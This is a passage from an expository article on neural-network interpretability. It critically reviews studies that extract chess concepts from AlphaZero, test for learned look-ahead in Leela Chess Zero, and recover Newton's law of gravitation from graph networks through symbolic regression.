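A probe's prediction can also differ from the reference value because the reference value leaves something out. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's value, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula ignores this because its search plays out exchanges before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The probe was therefore arguably right about these positions, even though its predictions didn't match Stockfish's values.

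### Readable concepts and used concepts

A high r² doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because the probe may be detecting something else that usually accompanies it. For example, exposed kings tend to have enemy pieces nearby, so a probe for king safety could do well on a network that only counts nearby enemy pieces. Testing the probe on new positions from the same kind of games doesn't rule this out, because exposed kings and nearby enemy pieces tend to occur together in those positions too.

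Interventions addressed this problem in Othello, but they are harder in chess because so many concepts depend on each other. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields the king from an enemy piece. Changing the position so that the opponent can no longer capture the queen may put the king in check, which changes two concepts at once. Editing the activations directly avoids this but may put the network in a state that never occurs in play, where its output means little.

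They did study how concepts relate to the network's output, by predicting its value from a weighted sum of concepts. When the concepts were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled near the piece values that beginners learn. With six of Stockfish's terms, material mattered first, from about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. These results describe how AlphaZero's evaluations developed, but they are still correlations, because a network without any internal representation of king safety could produce values that rise and fall with it.

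Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a study that later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, did intervene. They used a collection of puzzles with 100 positions for each strategic theme, found a concept vector v for each theme, and pushed the activations z towards it:

new z = (1 − α)z + αβ · (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) · v

Here ‖z‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, α sets how much of the original activations to replace, and β scales the replacement. With its activations changed this way, the network solved more of the theme's puzzles. Vectors that had done better on held-out examples produced larger gains. This is good evidence that the network uses directions like these to choose its moves, at least for themes that people had already named and illustrated.

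### A concept vector from two lines of play

For a concept without a name, there are no labelled positions to learn from. Schut and colleagues use AlphaZero's search instead. In any position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. They assume that a reason lies behind the preference, and that this reason corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the rejected line, they look for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute weights such that

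v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

At every move, the concept should be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the alternative. When AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. As written, the condition allows v = 0, which trivially satisfies every inequality, so a working version needs a margin, such as a difference of at least 1 at each move.

Suppose a layer has only three activations. Over three moves, they are (2, 1, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 1) in the preferred line, and (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 3) in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) selects the first activation, which is higher in the preferred line by 1, 2 and 2. No vector with a smaller sum of absolute weights puts the preferred line ahead by at least 1 at every move, so (1, 0, 0) is the solution.

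The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 activations, many more than there are moves in a few lines of play, so some vector will nearly always satisfy the inequalities, even if no concept influenced AlphaZero's choice. To narrow the options, they add rejected lines that branch off later in the preferred one. They also tested the general method on human concepts with known labels. The inequalities held for 99% of held-out comparisons at layer 19 for which pieces are on the board, 92% for strategic themes, and 76% for Stockfish's terms. An unrelated vector should get about half right.

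Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), describes where the candidate concepts came from. AlphaZero played 1,308 games from a wide range of openings. Schut kept the positions in which two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves and the stronger version's evaluations showed that the difference mattered. She then searched each of the resulting 3,974 positions for a concept. This method was less likely to find anything AlphaZero had learned before the weaker version, which suits a search for knowledge beyond the human level.

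Schut and colleagues next discarded vectors that fit only one position or meant nothing. They treat a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another, so they tested whether a weaker network could learn it. For each vector, they collected other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the same inequalities. The student was the latest saved copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions, using AlphaZero's move probabilities as the targets, and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

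Students trained on a concept's positions improved much faster on the test than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also did better than the second group on random positions. The selected positions were therefore better teaching material in general, and part of the students' progress was unrelated to the concept.

In another experiment in her thesis, Schut linked concepts that tend to occur in the same positions, then trained students on one concept. The students improved more on concepts linked to it than on unlinked ones, even after she subtracted the improvement of students trained on random positions. She reports this for two trained concepts, each with five linked and five unlinked concepts. This result suggests that the vectors represent something narrower than good chess play in general.

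### What "new" can mean

Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that were both teachable and new to people. They passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, then counted how many independent directions each set's activations covered. AlphaZero's games covered more than human games, with 8,269 compared to 7,857 at layer 19 and 6,771 compared to 6,544 at layer 23. The raw inputs covered slightly fewer directions for AlphaZero's games (728) than for human games (730), so the difference did not come from more varied input positions.

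They then scored each concept vector by trying to rebuild it from k directions taken from each set of games:

novelty = (error with k human directions) − (error with k AlphaZero directions)

A vector passed if the result was positive for every k tested. This requirement removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the teaching test, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The novelty test is weak. The vectors came from AlphaZero's own games, so directions from those games should usually fit them better. The network also trained on positions from its own play, and it may represent such positions in finer detail simply because they are familiar. Most importantly, the test compares AlphaZero's games with the games people have played, not with what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea well but avoid it in games because it is risky or takes too long to calculate.

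Schut concedes that novelty in chess is partly subjective. Any complex new concept will be related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material for long-term pressure, and describing it in ordinary words will make it sound familiar even if it is not. Her method does not produce descriptions, so she instead linked the new concepts to human ones in a large graph. The graph contains 29% of all possible links, so readers can learn rather little about a concept's meaning from its neighbours.

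One example shows how hard it is to decide whether a concept is new. AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The grandmaster had played the bishop to e3 at once. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a pawn weakness in this way is a known idea. They see the novelty in a later possibility, a queen sacrifice after which White continues developing pieces, and which works only because Black's pawn has moved. This could be a new concept or an unusual combination of two old ones, and no rule book or table of results can settle the question. Expert opinion is the closest thing to an answer key, and the players described some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural".

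### Four grandmasters

To find out whether people could learn the concepts, Schut and colleagues recruited Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik, a former world champion, was also an author of the 2021 study. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and part of its calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study gives the scores as percentages without names, and the numbers of correct answers follow from them:

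| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If all the answers were independent and the puzzles equally hard, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 4% of the time. But the puzzles came in groups of four on the same concept, and Schut and colleagues say that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and quality. Five of the eleven additional correct answers came from the player who had started at zero, while another player gained only one.

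The results for single concepts come from even fewer answers. On the concept with the bishop move, one grandmaster went from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. On a concept about playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but missed it in a later one. Schut and colleagues count this as a failure to learn and suggest that the concept may be hard or need more examples.

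A larger problem is that it's unclear what the players learned, if anything. The reported gains compare each player's later score with their earlier one. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player will have noticed that the answer is often a quiet or odd-looking move, that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do, and that it tends to play on both sides of the board. Schut and colleagues describe these patterns. A player who has noticed them will guess AlphaZero's moves more often without having learned any of the particular concepts. Practice with the format could also raise scores.

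The experiment with grandmasters lacked a control group of players who spent the same time on AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same final test. The student networks had a control of this kind, and it showed that part of their improvement was general. Scores would also rise without any learning if the final set of puzzles happened to be easier. Giving half the players the first and final sets in reverse order would check for this.

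The scores may also understate the effect. In the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. They had limited time and only four examples per concept, and they were already among the best players in the world, with little left to learn from ordinary training material. Under these conditions, I would not expect a real effect to produce much more than a few extra solved puzzles.

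### How much was left inside

Even a flawless study of this kind would show only that some of AlphaZero's knowledge had been extracted, not how much remained. *Challenge* (DanielFilan, 2021), a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, sets the far more demanding goal of knowing everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Someone who succeeded could predict the program's response to an unfamiliar strategy without running the program, and could write a new program that plays the same way without copying the network's weights.

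Much of the discussion under the post is about whether the goal makes sense. Donald Hobson pointed out that even for a program that computes square roots, it is unclear whether full understanding includes the proof that the method works or the exact rounding errors. A Go program might also contain far more rules of the form "in this situation, move here" than a person could ever read. DanielFilan doubted that training produces a plain list of memorised rules, and said he would accept an inexact description of the program's play that captured all the relevant details.

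Richard Ngo objected to the word "know". He argued that a trained network knows things about Go much as a dog knows things about running, and that turning an athlete's instincts into a set of statements seems unmanageable. He also worried that several plans for AI safety had come to depend on very optimistic expectations about interpretability. DanielFilan replied that statements like "it's a good idea to do x in case y" would count. He thought the task would probably take a massive effort, but that such efforts sometimes work.

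Nisan, another commenter, proposed the weaker goal of building a system that can correctly explain any move, position or principle as the program understands it, so nobody would have to hold all the knowledge at once. But adamShimi noted that the user would still have to ask the right questions. Nisan also suggested compressing the program's knowledge into a one-year course for professional players. Schut and colleagues attempted something similar on a very small scale.

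By any of these standards, a lot of AlphaZero's knowledge has yet to be extracted. McGrath and colleagues also broke its activations into 36 recurring patterns per layer without using any labels, an earlier method related to the sparse autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues scored on Othello and chess. Some patterns were easy to interpret, such as one that counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. Schut and colleagues looked only for sparse linear vectors, and for a single concept behind each plan. The candidates they discarded may include real knowledge that the student network was too weak to learn.

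Some of what remains may not be knowledge about chess. Hobson observed that a second Go program, trained in the same way from a different random start, would often choose different moves, and that no theory could recover such accidents. McGrath and colleagues found such differences when they compared how four training runs of AlphaZero played the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which Black has two main replies. Two of the networks gave about 90% of their probability to one reply, and the other two gave nearly as much to the other. In chess theory, there is no major difference between the two replies. A complete account of any one network would include its preference, but someone learning about chess would have to compare several networks to find out that the preference was arbitrary.

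## Leela Chess Zero: whether the network looks ahead

McGrath and colleagues inferred that AlphaZero's network looks ahead even without its search algorithm. To test whether a chess network does this, researchers gave the open-source Leela Chess Zero tactical puzzles in which a chess engine can work through the alternatives and establish that one line of play wins. The researchers therefore know the right move, but not how the network arrives at it. The network might work out the line, like a player thinking "I go there, he takes, I give mate", or it might recognise a type of position in which a certain move tends to be good. Its training could have produced either, because it learned to imitate the results of a search and could have done so with or without a search of its own.

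### The network without its search program

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Leela with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It is a transformer like OthelloGPT, but it takes the board as input rather than a list of moves. It keeps a separate set of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. The 24 attention heads in each layer carry information between squares. Each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that determine how much information each square takes from every other.

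A move's score depends only on the network's final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it goes to. Jenner and colleagues therefore hypothesized that if the network also represents future moves, it may do so on the squares of those moves.

Jenner and colleagues ran the network once per position and took its move probabilities, without any search. The network plays well even this way. A bot that uses a slightly smaller version reached a rating above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs. The original network also receives earlier positions from the game. The researchers fine-tuned it to use only the current position, so that they could alter that position without inventing earlier positions to go with it.

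Many positions don't require look-ahead, so the test set contains only difficult ones. It started as 900,000 Lichess puzzles and excluded those that a much smaller network could solve, those that Leela could not solve, and those where the opponent's reply was not obvious. About 22,500 remained. In these studies, every turn by either player counts as a move, so the third move of a line is the first player's second turn.

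### A knight sacrifice

Suppose Black has a king on h8, a rook on g8 and pawns on g7 and h7. White has a king on a1, a knight on e5 and a rook on d4. White moves the knight to g6, giving check. The black king has no free square, so Black must take the knight with the h-pawn. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. A player who only counts pieces would reject the first move because it gives away a knight. If Black had another pawn on h6, it would block the rook's check and the sacrifice would fail.

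In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues show, the winning line is knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4 mate. For each puzzle, they made an altered copy with one small change, on h6 in this case, that turns the winning move into a bad one. To avoid changes with an obvious effect, they looked for ones that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected a small network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the winning move loses probability, the original activations contained information that Leela needed.

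In the early layers, the replacement matters most on h6, where the two boards differ. In the late layers, it matters most on g6, which the network uses to score the knight move. Neither result is surprising, but in the middle layers it matters most on h4, which the rook will not reach until two moves later.

The pattern holds across the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds:

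log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

At layer 10, replacing the activations on the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the altered square, averaged only 0.55.

They also found a possible route for the information, a head in layer 12 called L12H12. It often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's, in this case from h4 to g6. Setting the single attention weight linking those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

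Other heads have weights that match how a particular piece moves. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. One would expect this if the network used its rook heads to compute what a rook on h4 would attack.

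A probe given the first move's target square predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The puzzles made this easier because they all had forced lines that Leela solved. The comparison with an untrained network also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. A trained network may mark the squares where a rook could give a dangerous check, and in a forced puzzle the next move often goes to such a square. The probe could then succeed even if the network had not put any moves in order. The interventions are better evidence because they show that the network's choice of first move depends on the third move's target square.

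### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves and grouped the puzzles by where the moves land. The knight sacrifice belongs to group 112, because the first two moves go to the same square and the third goes to another. In group 123 all three squares differ, and in group 122 the third move captures the piece that has just moved.

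The third move's square matters most in group 112, less in 123 and least in 122. This qualifies the earlier averages, because the first two moves go to the same square in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, compared with 47% before they filtered the puzzles. Their results were weaker for the remaining 17%, where the L12H12 weight from the third square to the first had less effect than the head's other weights combined.

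Cruz found a similar order for the fifth move. Replacing activations on its square has a strong effect in group 11223, where the third, fourth and fifth moves repeat the sacrifice pattern, and almost none in 11233. L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move's square in some groups. The network therefore seems to reuse the same mechanism at different points in a line, which is some evidence that it learned a general procedure rather than memorised three-move tricks. The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Replacing activations on its square has a small effect, and a probe finds the square only slightly more often than in an untrained network.

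The evidence for look-ahead is less clear for the opponent's replies. Probes can predict the replies from the activations with high accuracy, but replacing the activations on the replies' squares has little effect unless the player's own moves use the same squares. If the network works through the line in order, the reply is a necessary step, so replacing those activations should have a larger effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation.

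They had not tested whether the network compares several lines, so Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gave at least 30% to each of two first moves and had a clear continuation for both. Only 609 of more than four million puzzles met all the conditions. Replacing activations on the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. But the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so lowering the probability of one leading candidate tends to raise the other's. The experiment therefore shows that each candidate depends on its own future squares, but not that the network compares the two lines.

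Cruz concedes that these methods cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A pattern detector for the knight sacrifice would also have to check that a rook can reach h4 and that the pawn's capture opens the file. It would need information from h4, so damaging the activations there would break it. Most of the interventions would therefore have the same results in a network that uses such a detector as in one that plays through the moves one by one.

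### Solutions that the network drops

Cruz noticed that L12H12 sometimes carries information along the winning line even when Leela chooses another move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied such cases on a large scale in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which they have since revised. They used the same network, although they give its size as about 95 million parameters. To see which move the network ranks highest after a given layer, they removed the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the output. In a tournament between these cut-off versions, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,082 after the eleventh and 2,268 for the full network.

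In many puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and, using the same selection rules, 23,601 that the network solved. The winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles and involves a sacrifice in 87.3%. In 68.3% of them, the network plays a quiet move instead of the winning one.

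The network has so many layers that one of them will sometimes favour the right move by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The third move's square was still unusually important, and a probe could identify it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. This suggests that the network represents much of the winning line even in positions where it plays a different move.

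However, they did not show that look-ahead alone produces the solutions in the earlier layers. They selected the forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the single L12H12 weight displaced the correct move in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, the network had enough other support for the move to keep it first.

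They attribute the forgotten puzzles to late layers that favour safe play. They measured this with terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety and threats, and found that the later layers put more probability on moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations near the end of the network in a direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles and raised the share solved in a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%.

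But the same push also let the network solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to recover. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so any change that makes the network more aggressive should raise its score. Random directions helped much less, so the preference for safety probably plays a part, but the experiment identifies it as the cause less precisely than the 71.7% figure suggests.

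Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used during training on the forgotten puzzles, and it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network toward that move rather than its final choice. They suggest that the network learned a preference that works well in ordinary games and also applies it in rare positions where it is wrong.

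The forgotten puzzles show that an accurate account of the network's look-ahead can still give a wrong prediction of its move. Jenner and colleagues had studied only puzzles that the network solves. In those, the look-ahead and the final choice agree, which can make finding the line seem enough to determine the move.

### A mate in one

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow a network's whole computation instead of testing for a particular kind of look-ahead. They studied BT4, a newer and wider Leela network that also has 15 layers. Without search, it finds the right move in 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

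Lin and colleagues trained sparse replacements for the network's components. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but each one approximates a component's output from its input. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any one square. The replacements account for at least 60% of the variation in each component's output, so they can miss a substantial part of the computation. The researchers mapped the features that support each move by removing features one at a time and recording how this changed the move's probability and the activation of later features.

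The maps for the network's top two moves shared only 7.05% of their features on average, and 1.63% in positions where one move was clearly ahead. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about the candidates. But some of the separation is built into the network, which computes each move's score from the squares where that move starts and ends.

The main example is a position where White can give checkmate in one move by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 cannot defend the pawn because a black knight on g7 blocks it. BT4 gives the mate a probability of only 28.8%, while its most likely move is a pawn capture, at 35.8%.

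Some of the features for the mating move correspond to reasons a chess book would give. These include features that represent the bishop's control of h7, and cutting their connection to the bishop lowered the probability of the mate to 23.4%. Another feature represents the squares that the black rook defends. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability fell to 9.3%.

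Removing the feature that marks White's own pawn on g2 had a far larger effect, raising the probability of the mate to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%. This pawn has no part in the mate. Lin and colleagues think the pawn leads the network to overrate defensive considerations, such as the protection of White's queen and the threat from Black's rook. They have good evidence that the pawn matters to the network, but their evidence for this explanation is much weaker. Intervening on these intermediate steps moved the probabilities by only two to four percentage points, compared with more than 60 for the pawn itself.

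A chess engine would confirm that the queen's capture is mate, that the bishop supports it and that the rook cannot reach h7. An explanation of the network based on these facts would fully match the engine's analysis and refer to features the network really uses, but it would wrongly predict that the network plays the mate. The engine's analysis would not lead a researcher to examine the g2 pawn, because the mate works with or without it. To find such an error, a researcher has to change details that do not affect the solution and check whether the network's choice changes.

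## The solar system: Newton's law from a graph network by symbolic regression

In the chess studies, researchers searched an ordinary network for information that could have been anywhere in it. Physicists can make extraction easier by building a network whose parts correspond to the parts of a theory. If one part has to compute the force between two bodies, symbolic regression only needs to find a formula for that part. Researchers used this approach to recover Newton's law of gravitation from the motions of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. However, the network may have yielded Newton's law only because its designers built Newtonian ideas into it.

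### Messages between bodies

A graph network represents a system as nodes connected by edges. Here each node is a body and each edge connects two bodies. For every edge, a small neural network φᵉ takes the features v of the receiving body i and the sending body j, such as their positions and masses, and computes a list of numbers called a message:

eᵢⱼ = φᵉ(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Each node adds up its incoming messages, and a second small network φᵛ predicts the body's acceleration from the sum and the body's own features:

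aᵢ = φᵛ(vᵢ, Σⱼ eᵢⱼ)

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. A force acts between each pair of bodies, the forces on a body add up, and its acceleration is the total force divided by its mass. But training only compares the predicted accelerations with the true ones, so the messages don't have to be forces.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, argued that messages will line up with forces if they have as few components as possible. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours, and give the receiving body a mass of 1, so that its acceleration equals the force on it. With one neighbour, φᵛ turns the message e₁ into the force f₁. With two neighbours, it has to turn e₁ + e₂ into f₁ + f₂. Therefore

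φᵛ(e₁ + e₂) = φᵛ(e₁) + φᵛ(e₂)

So φᵛ computes each component of the force as a weighted sum of message components. If messages and forces have the same number of components (two for motion in a plane), one can reverse this calculation to write each message component as a weighted sum of force components.

The conclusion no longer follows if the message has extra components. For example, if the force is (fx, fy), the message could be (fx, fy + c, c), where c is any number that varies from pair to pair. Subtracting the third component from the second gives fy, so the predictions are perfect, but neither of these components needs to look like a force. A message with only two components couldn't carry c separately, so c couldn't be subtracted.

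Cranmer and colleagues tested this on simulated systems of four or eight particles, training the network in four ways. An unrestricted network had 100 message components. A "bottleneck" network had as many components as the space had dimensions, two or three. A third version had 100 components, but training penalized the sum of their absolute values. In a fourth, noise was added to the messages and training penalized the information they carried. They then took the message components that varied most and measured how well a weighted sum of the true force components fitted them (r² = 1 is perfect). They did this for charges, springs and forces proportional to 1/r and 1/r², each in two and three dimensions.

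| Messages | r² with true forces | Force laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.000 to 0.036 | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 0.947 to 1.000 | 8 of 8 |
| Penalty on size | 0.977 to 1.000, but below 0.005 for charges | 6 of 8 |
| Noise and penalty on information | 0.185 to 0.883 | 4 of 8 |

The unrestricted networks predicted accelerations about as well as those with a bottleneck or a penalty on size, and better than those with added noise. For springs in two dimensions, the test error was 0.047 without restrictions, 0.046 with a bottleneck, 0.045 with a penalty on size and 1.7 with added noise. So good predictions did not make the law readable. But by the argument above, an unrestricted message should still contain the force, because φᵛ extracts it. A linear probe from all 100 components to the force might have found it. The researchers instead predicted components from the force, and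 tested only the components that varied most.

### How the search chooses a formula

To turn a message into a formula, Cranmer and colleagues recorded its most variable component for 5,000 pairs of particles. They gave these values to Eureqa, a symbolic regression program, along with the particles' masses and charges, the displacements Δx and Δy between them, and their distance r. Eureqa changes and recombines formulas at random and keeps those that are simple and accurate. It returns the most accurate formula it found at each length. Length is the number of variables, constants and operations, with complicated operations such as logarithms counted three times.

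A longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, so accuracy alone cannot decide. Each formula gets a score based on its improvement over the next shorter one:

score = −(change in the logarithm of the error) / (change in length)

The highest score goes to the formula where a little extra length reduces the error most. These are some of the published formulas for a 1/r force in two dimensions, with scores worked out from their errors:

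| Length | Formula for the message component | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx / r² | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx / r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx) / r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The selected formula has length 16 and the right form. Dividing Δx and Δy by r² gives a force whose size falls off as 1/r, and 4.59 and −15.5 are the weights this message component gives to the two directions. The formula includes the sending particle's mass m₂ but not the receiving particle's mass m₁. The force is proportional to both masses, but m₁ cancels in the acceleration, so the message doesn't need to include it.

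The preference for short formulas can also remove a real term. Applying the same rule to the published list for a 1/r² force gives −142m₂Δy / r³ a score of 0.44, slightly above the 0.42 for a longer formula that includes both directions. The shorter formula has the right mass and the right power of distance, but it leaves out Δx, and its error is almost nine times as large. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), a reviewer noticed that a three-dimensional example was similarly missing the expected Δz.

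The design of the network also determines whether symbolic regression finds a law for forces or for energies. On the same simulations, Cranmer and colleagues trained a network that adds up energies instead of forces and derives the motion from the total. Symbolic regression then returned energy formulas. For two charges, it found 0.0019q₁q₂ / r plus terms that do not affect the motion. Physicists can describe such systems either way, and the researchers chose which description the network used.

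### A formula without an answer key

Cranmer and colleagues also tried their method on a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. The researchers wanted to predict how far the density at a halo exceeds the average, δ, from the halo's own properties and those of its neighbours. They used 215,854 halos from a simulation of the Universe. Under the penalty on message size, the network used only one of its 100 message components, and the search produced this formula:

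δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Here M is a halo's mass, r is the distance between two halos, and the C's are fitted constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that adds up the mass of all halos within 20 units (about 60 million light years).

Like the hand-designed formula, the new one in effect adds up the mass within a sphere, but its radius is fitted to the data. The fitted exponent C₇ is 20.3, which makes the distance term cut off almost abruptly. If a neighbour's contribution falls to half at some distance, it is still at 99% of its full value at 0.8 times that distance and down to 1% at 1.25 times. Some of the improvement may come from fitting the radius, or from having seven adjustable constants instead of three. Fitting the radius in the hand-designed formula as well would have been a fairer comparison.

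There was no known correct formula to compare with, so the best available check was an out-of-distribution test. Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest and obtained a formula of the same form. The network's error was 0.063 on its training data and 0.142 on the dense halos, while the formula's error rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. This is good evidence that the formula captures a real pattern, at least in this simulation. It also means that the formula does not accurately describe the network, because the error of an accurate description would also have risen sharply on the dense halos.

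### Thirty years of orbits

In the particle simulations, the network received every particle's mass. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, studied the solar system and treated the masses as unknown. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and all moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kilograms) from NASA's Horizons service. The data cover 1980 to 2013 in steps of 30 minutes. They trained the network on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and kept the last three for validation.

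Horizons computed these half-hourly positions of 31 bodies over 33 years from orbits that astronomers had fitted to observations using gravitational theory. The paper describes the computed positions as observations, but they are cleaner than telescope sightings, and Newton's law was used to produce them.

The network gives each body one adjustable number vᵢ, which plays the role of its mass. For each of the 465 pairs, an edge function f takes the two bodies' numbers and the displacement dᵢⱼ between them and returns a force. The network gives the other body the same force in the opposite direction, as Newton's third law requires. Then it applies the second law by adding up the forces on each body and dividing by its number:

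aᵢ = (1 / vᵢ) Σⱼ f(vᵢ, vⱼ, dᵢⱼ)

Training adjusts f and the 31 numbers together until the predicted accelerations match the data. Lemos and colleagues also rotated the whole system at random during training, so that the network would not treat any direction as special. They used logarithmic scales for distances and forces because both vary enormously in the solar system.

The trained network predicted the next acceleration well, but when it ran on its own predictions, its orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. The learned masses were wrong by 9.1% on average.

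Next, the researchers isolated the edge function. They recorded its inputs and outputs for 500 pairs of bodies at random times and searched for a formula with PySR, an open-source program similar to Eureqa. The search could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and it received the distance r as an additional input. PySR tested more than 100 million formulas and scored them by the drop in error for each increase in length. The winner was

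F = −G · M₁M₂ · d / r³

This is Newton's law of gravitation. The displacement d has length r, so the size of the force is GM₁M₂ / r². Lemos and colleagues also used the highest-scoring formulas to simulate the three validation years, and none of them did better than Newton's law.

Finally, they replaced the edge function with the formula and refitted the masses and G. The average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The simulated orbits were now as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

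### What accelerations cannot determine

Accelerations do not reveal masses in kilograms. Suppose body A accelerates at 2 towards body B, and B accelerates at 8 towards A. Because the two forces have the same size, A must have four times the mass of B. Masses of 4 and 1 with a force of 8 fit the data, but so do masses of 40 and 10 with a force of 80:

A: 8 / 4 = 80 / 40 = 2

B: 8 / 1 = 80 / 10 = 8

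Multiplying every mass and every force by the same constant leaves all accelerations unchanged, however many bodies there are. In Newton's formula, making all masses ten times as large multiplies M₁M₂ by 100, so G must be ten times smaller for the force to grow only tenfold. Lemos and colleagues therefore set the Sun's mass to 1, and the other masses and the value of G are relative to that choice.

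Without the third law, the learned numbers would not have to be masses. The network could store the square of each mass instead and divide the force by that. The edge function could compensate by multiplying the force on each body by an extra factor of that body's mass, and all predictions would stay the same. But the forces within a pair would then be unequal unless the masses were equal, so the third law rules this out.

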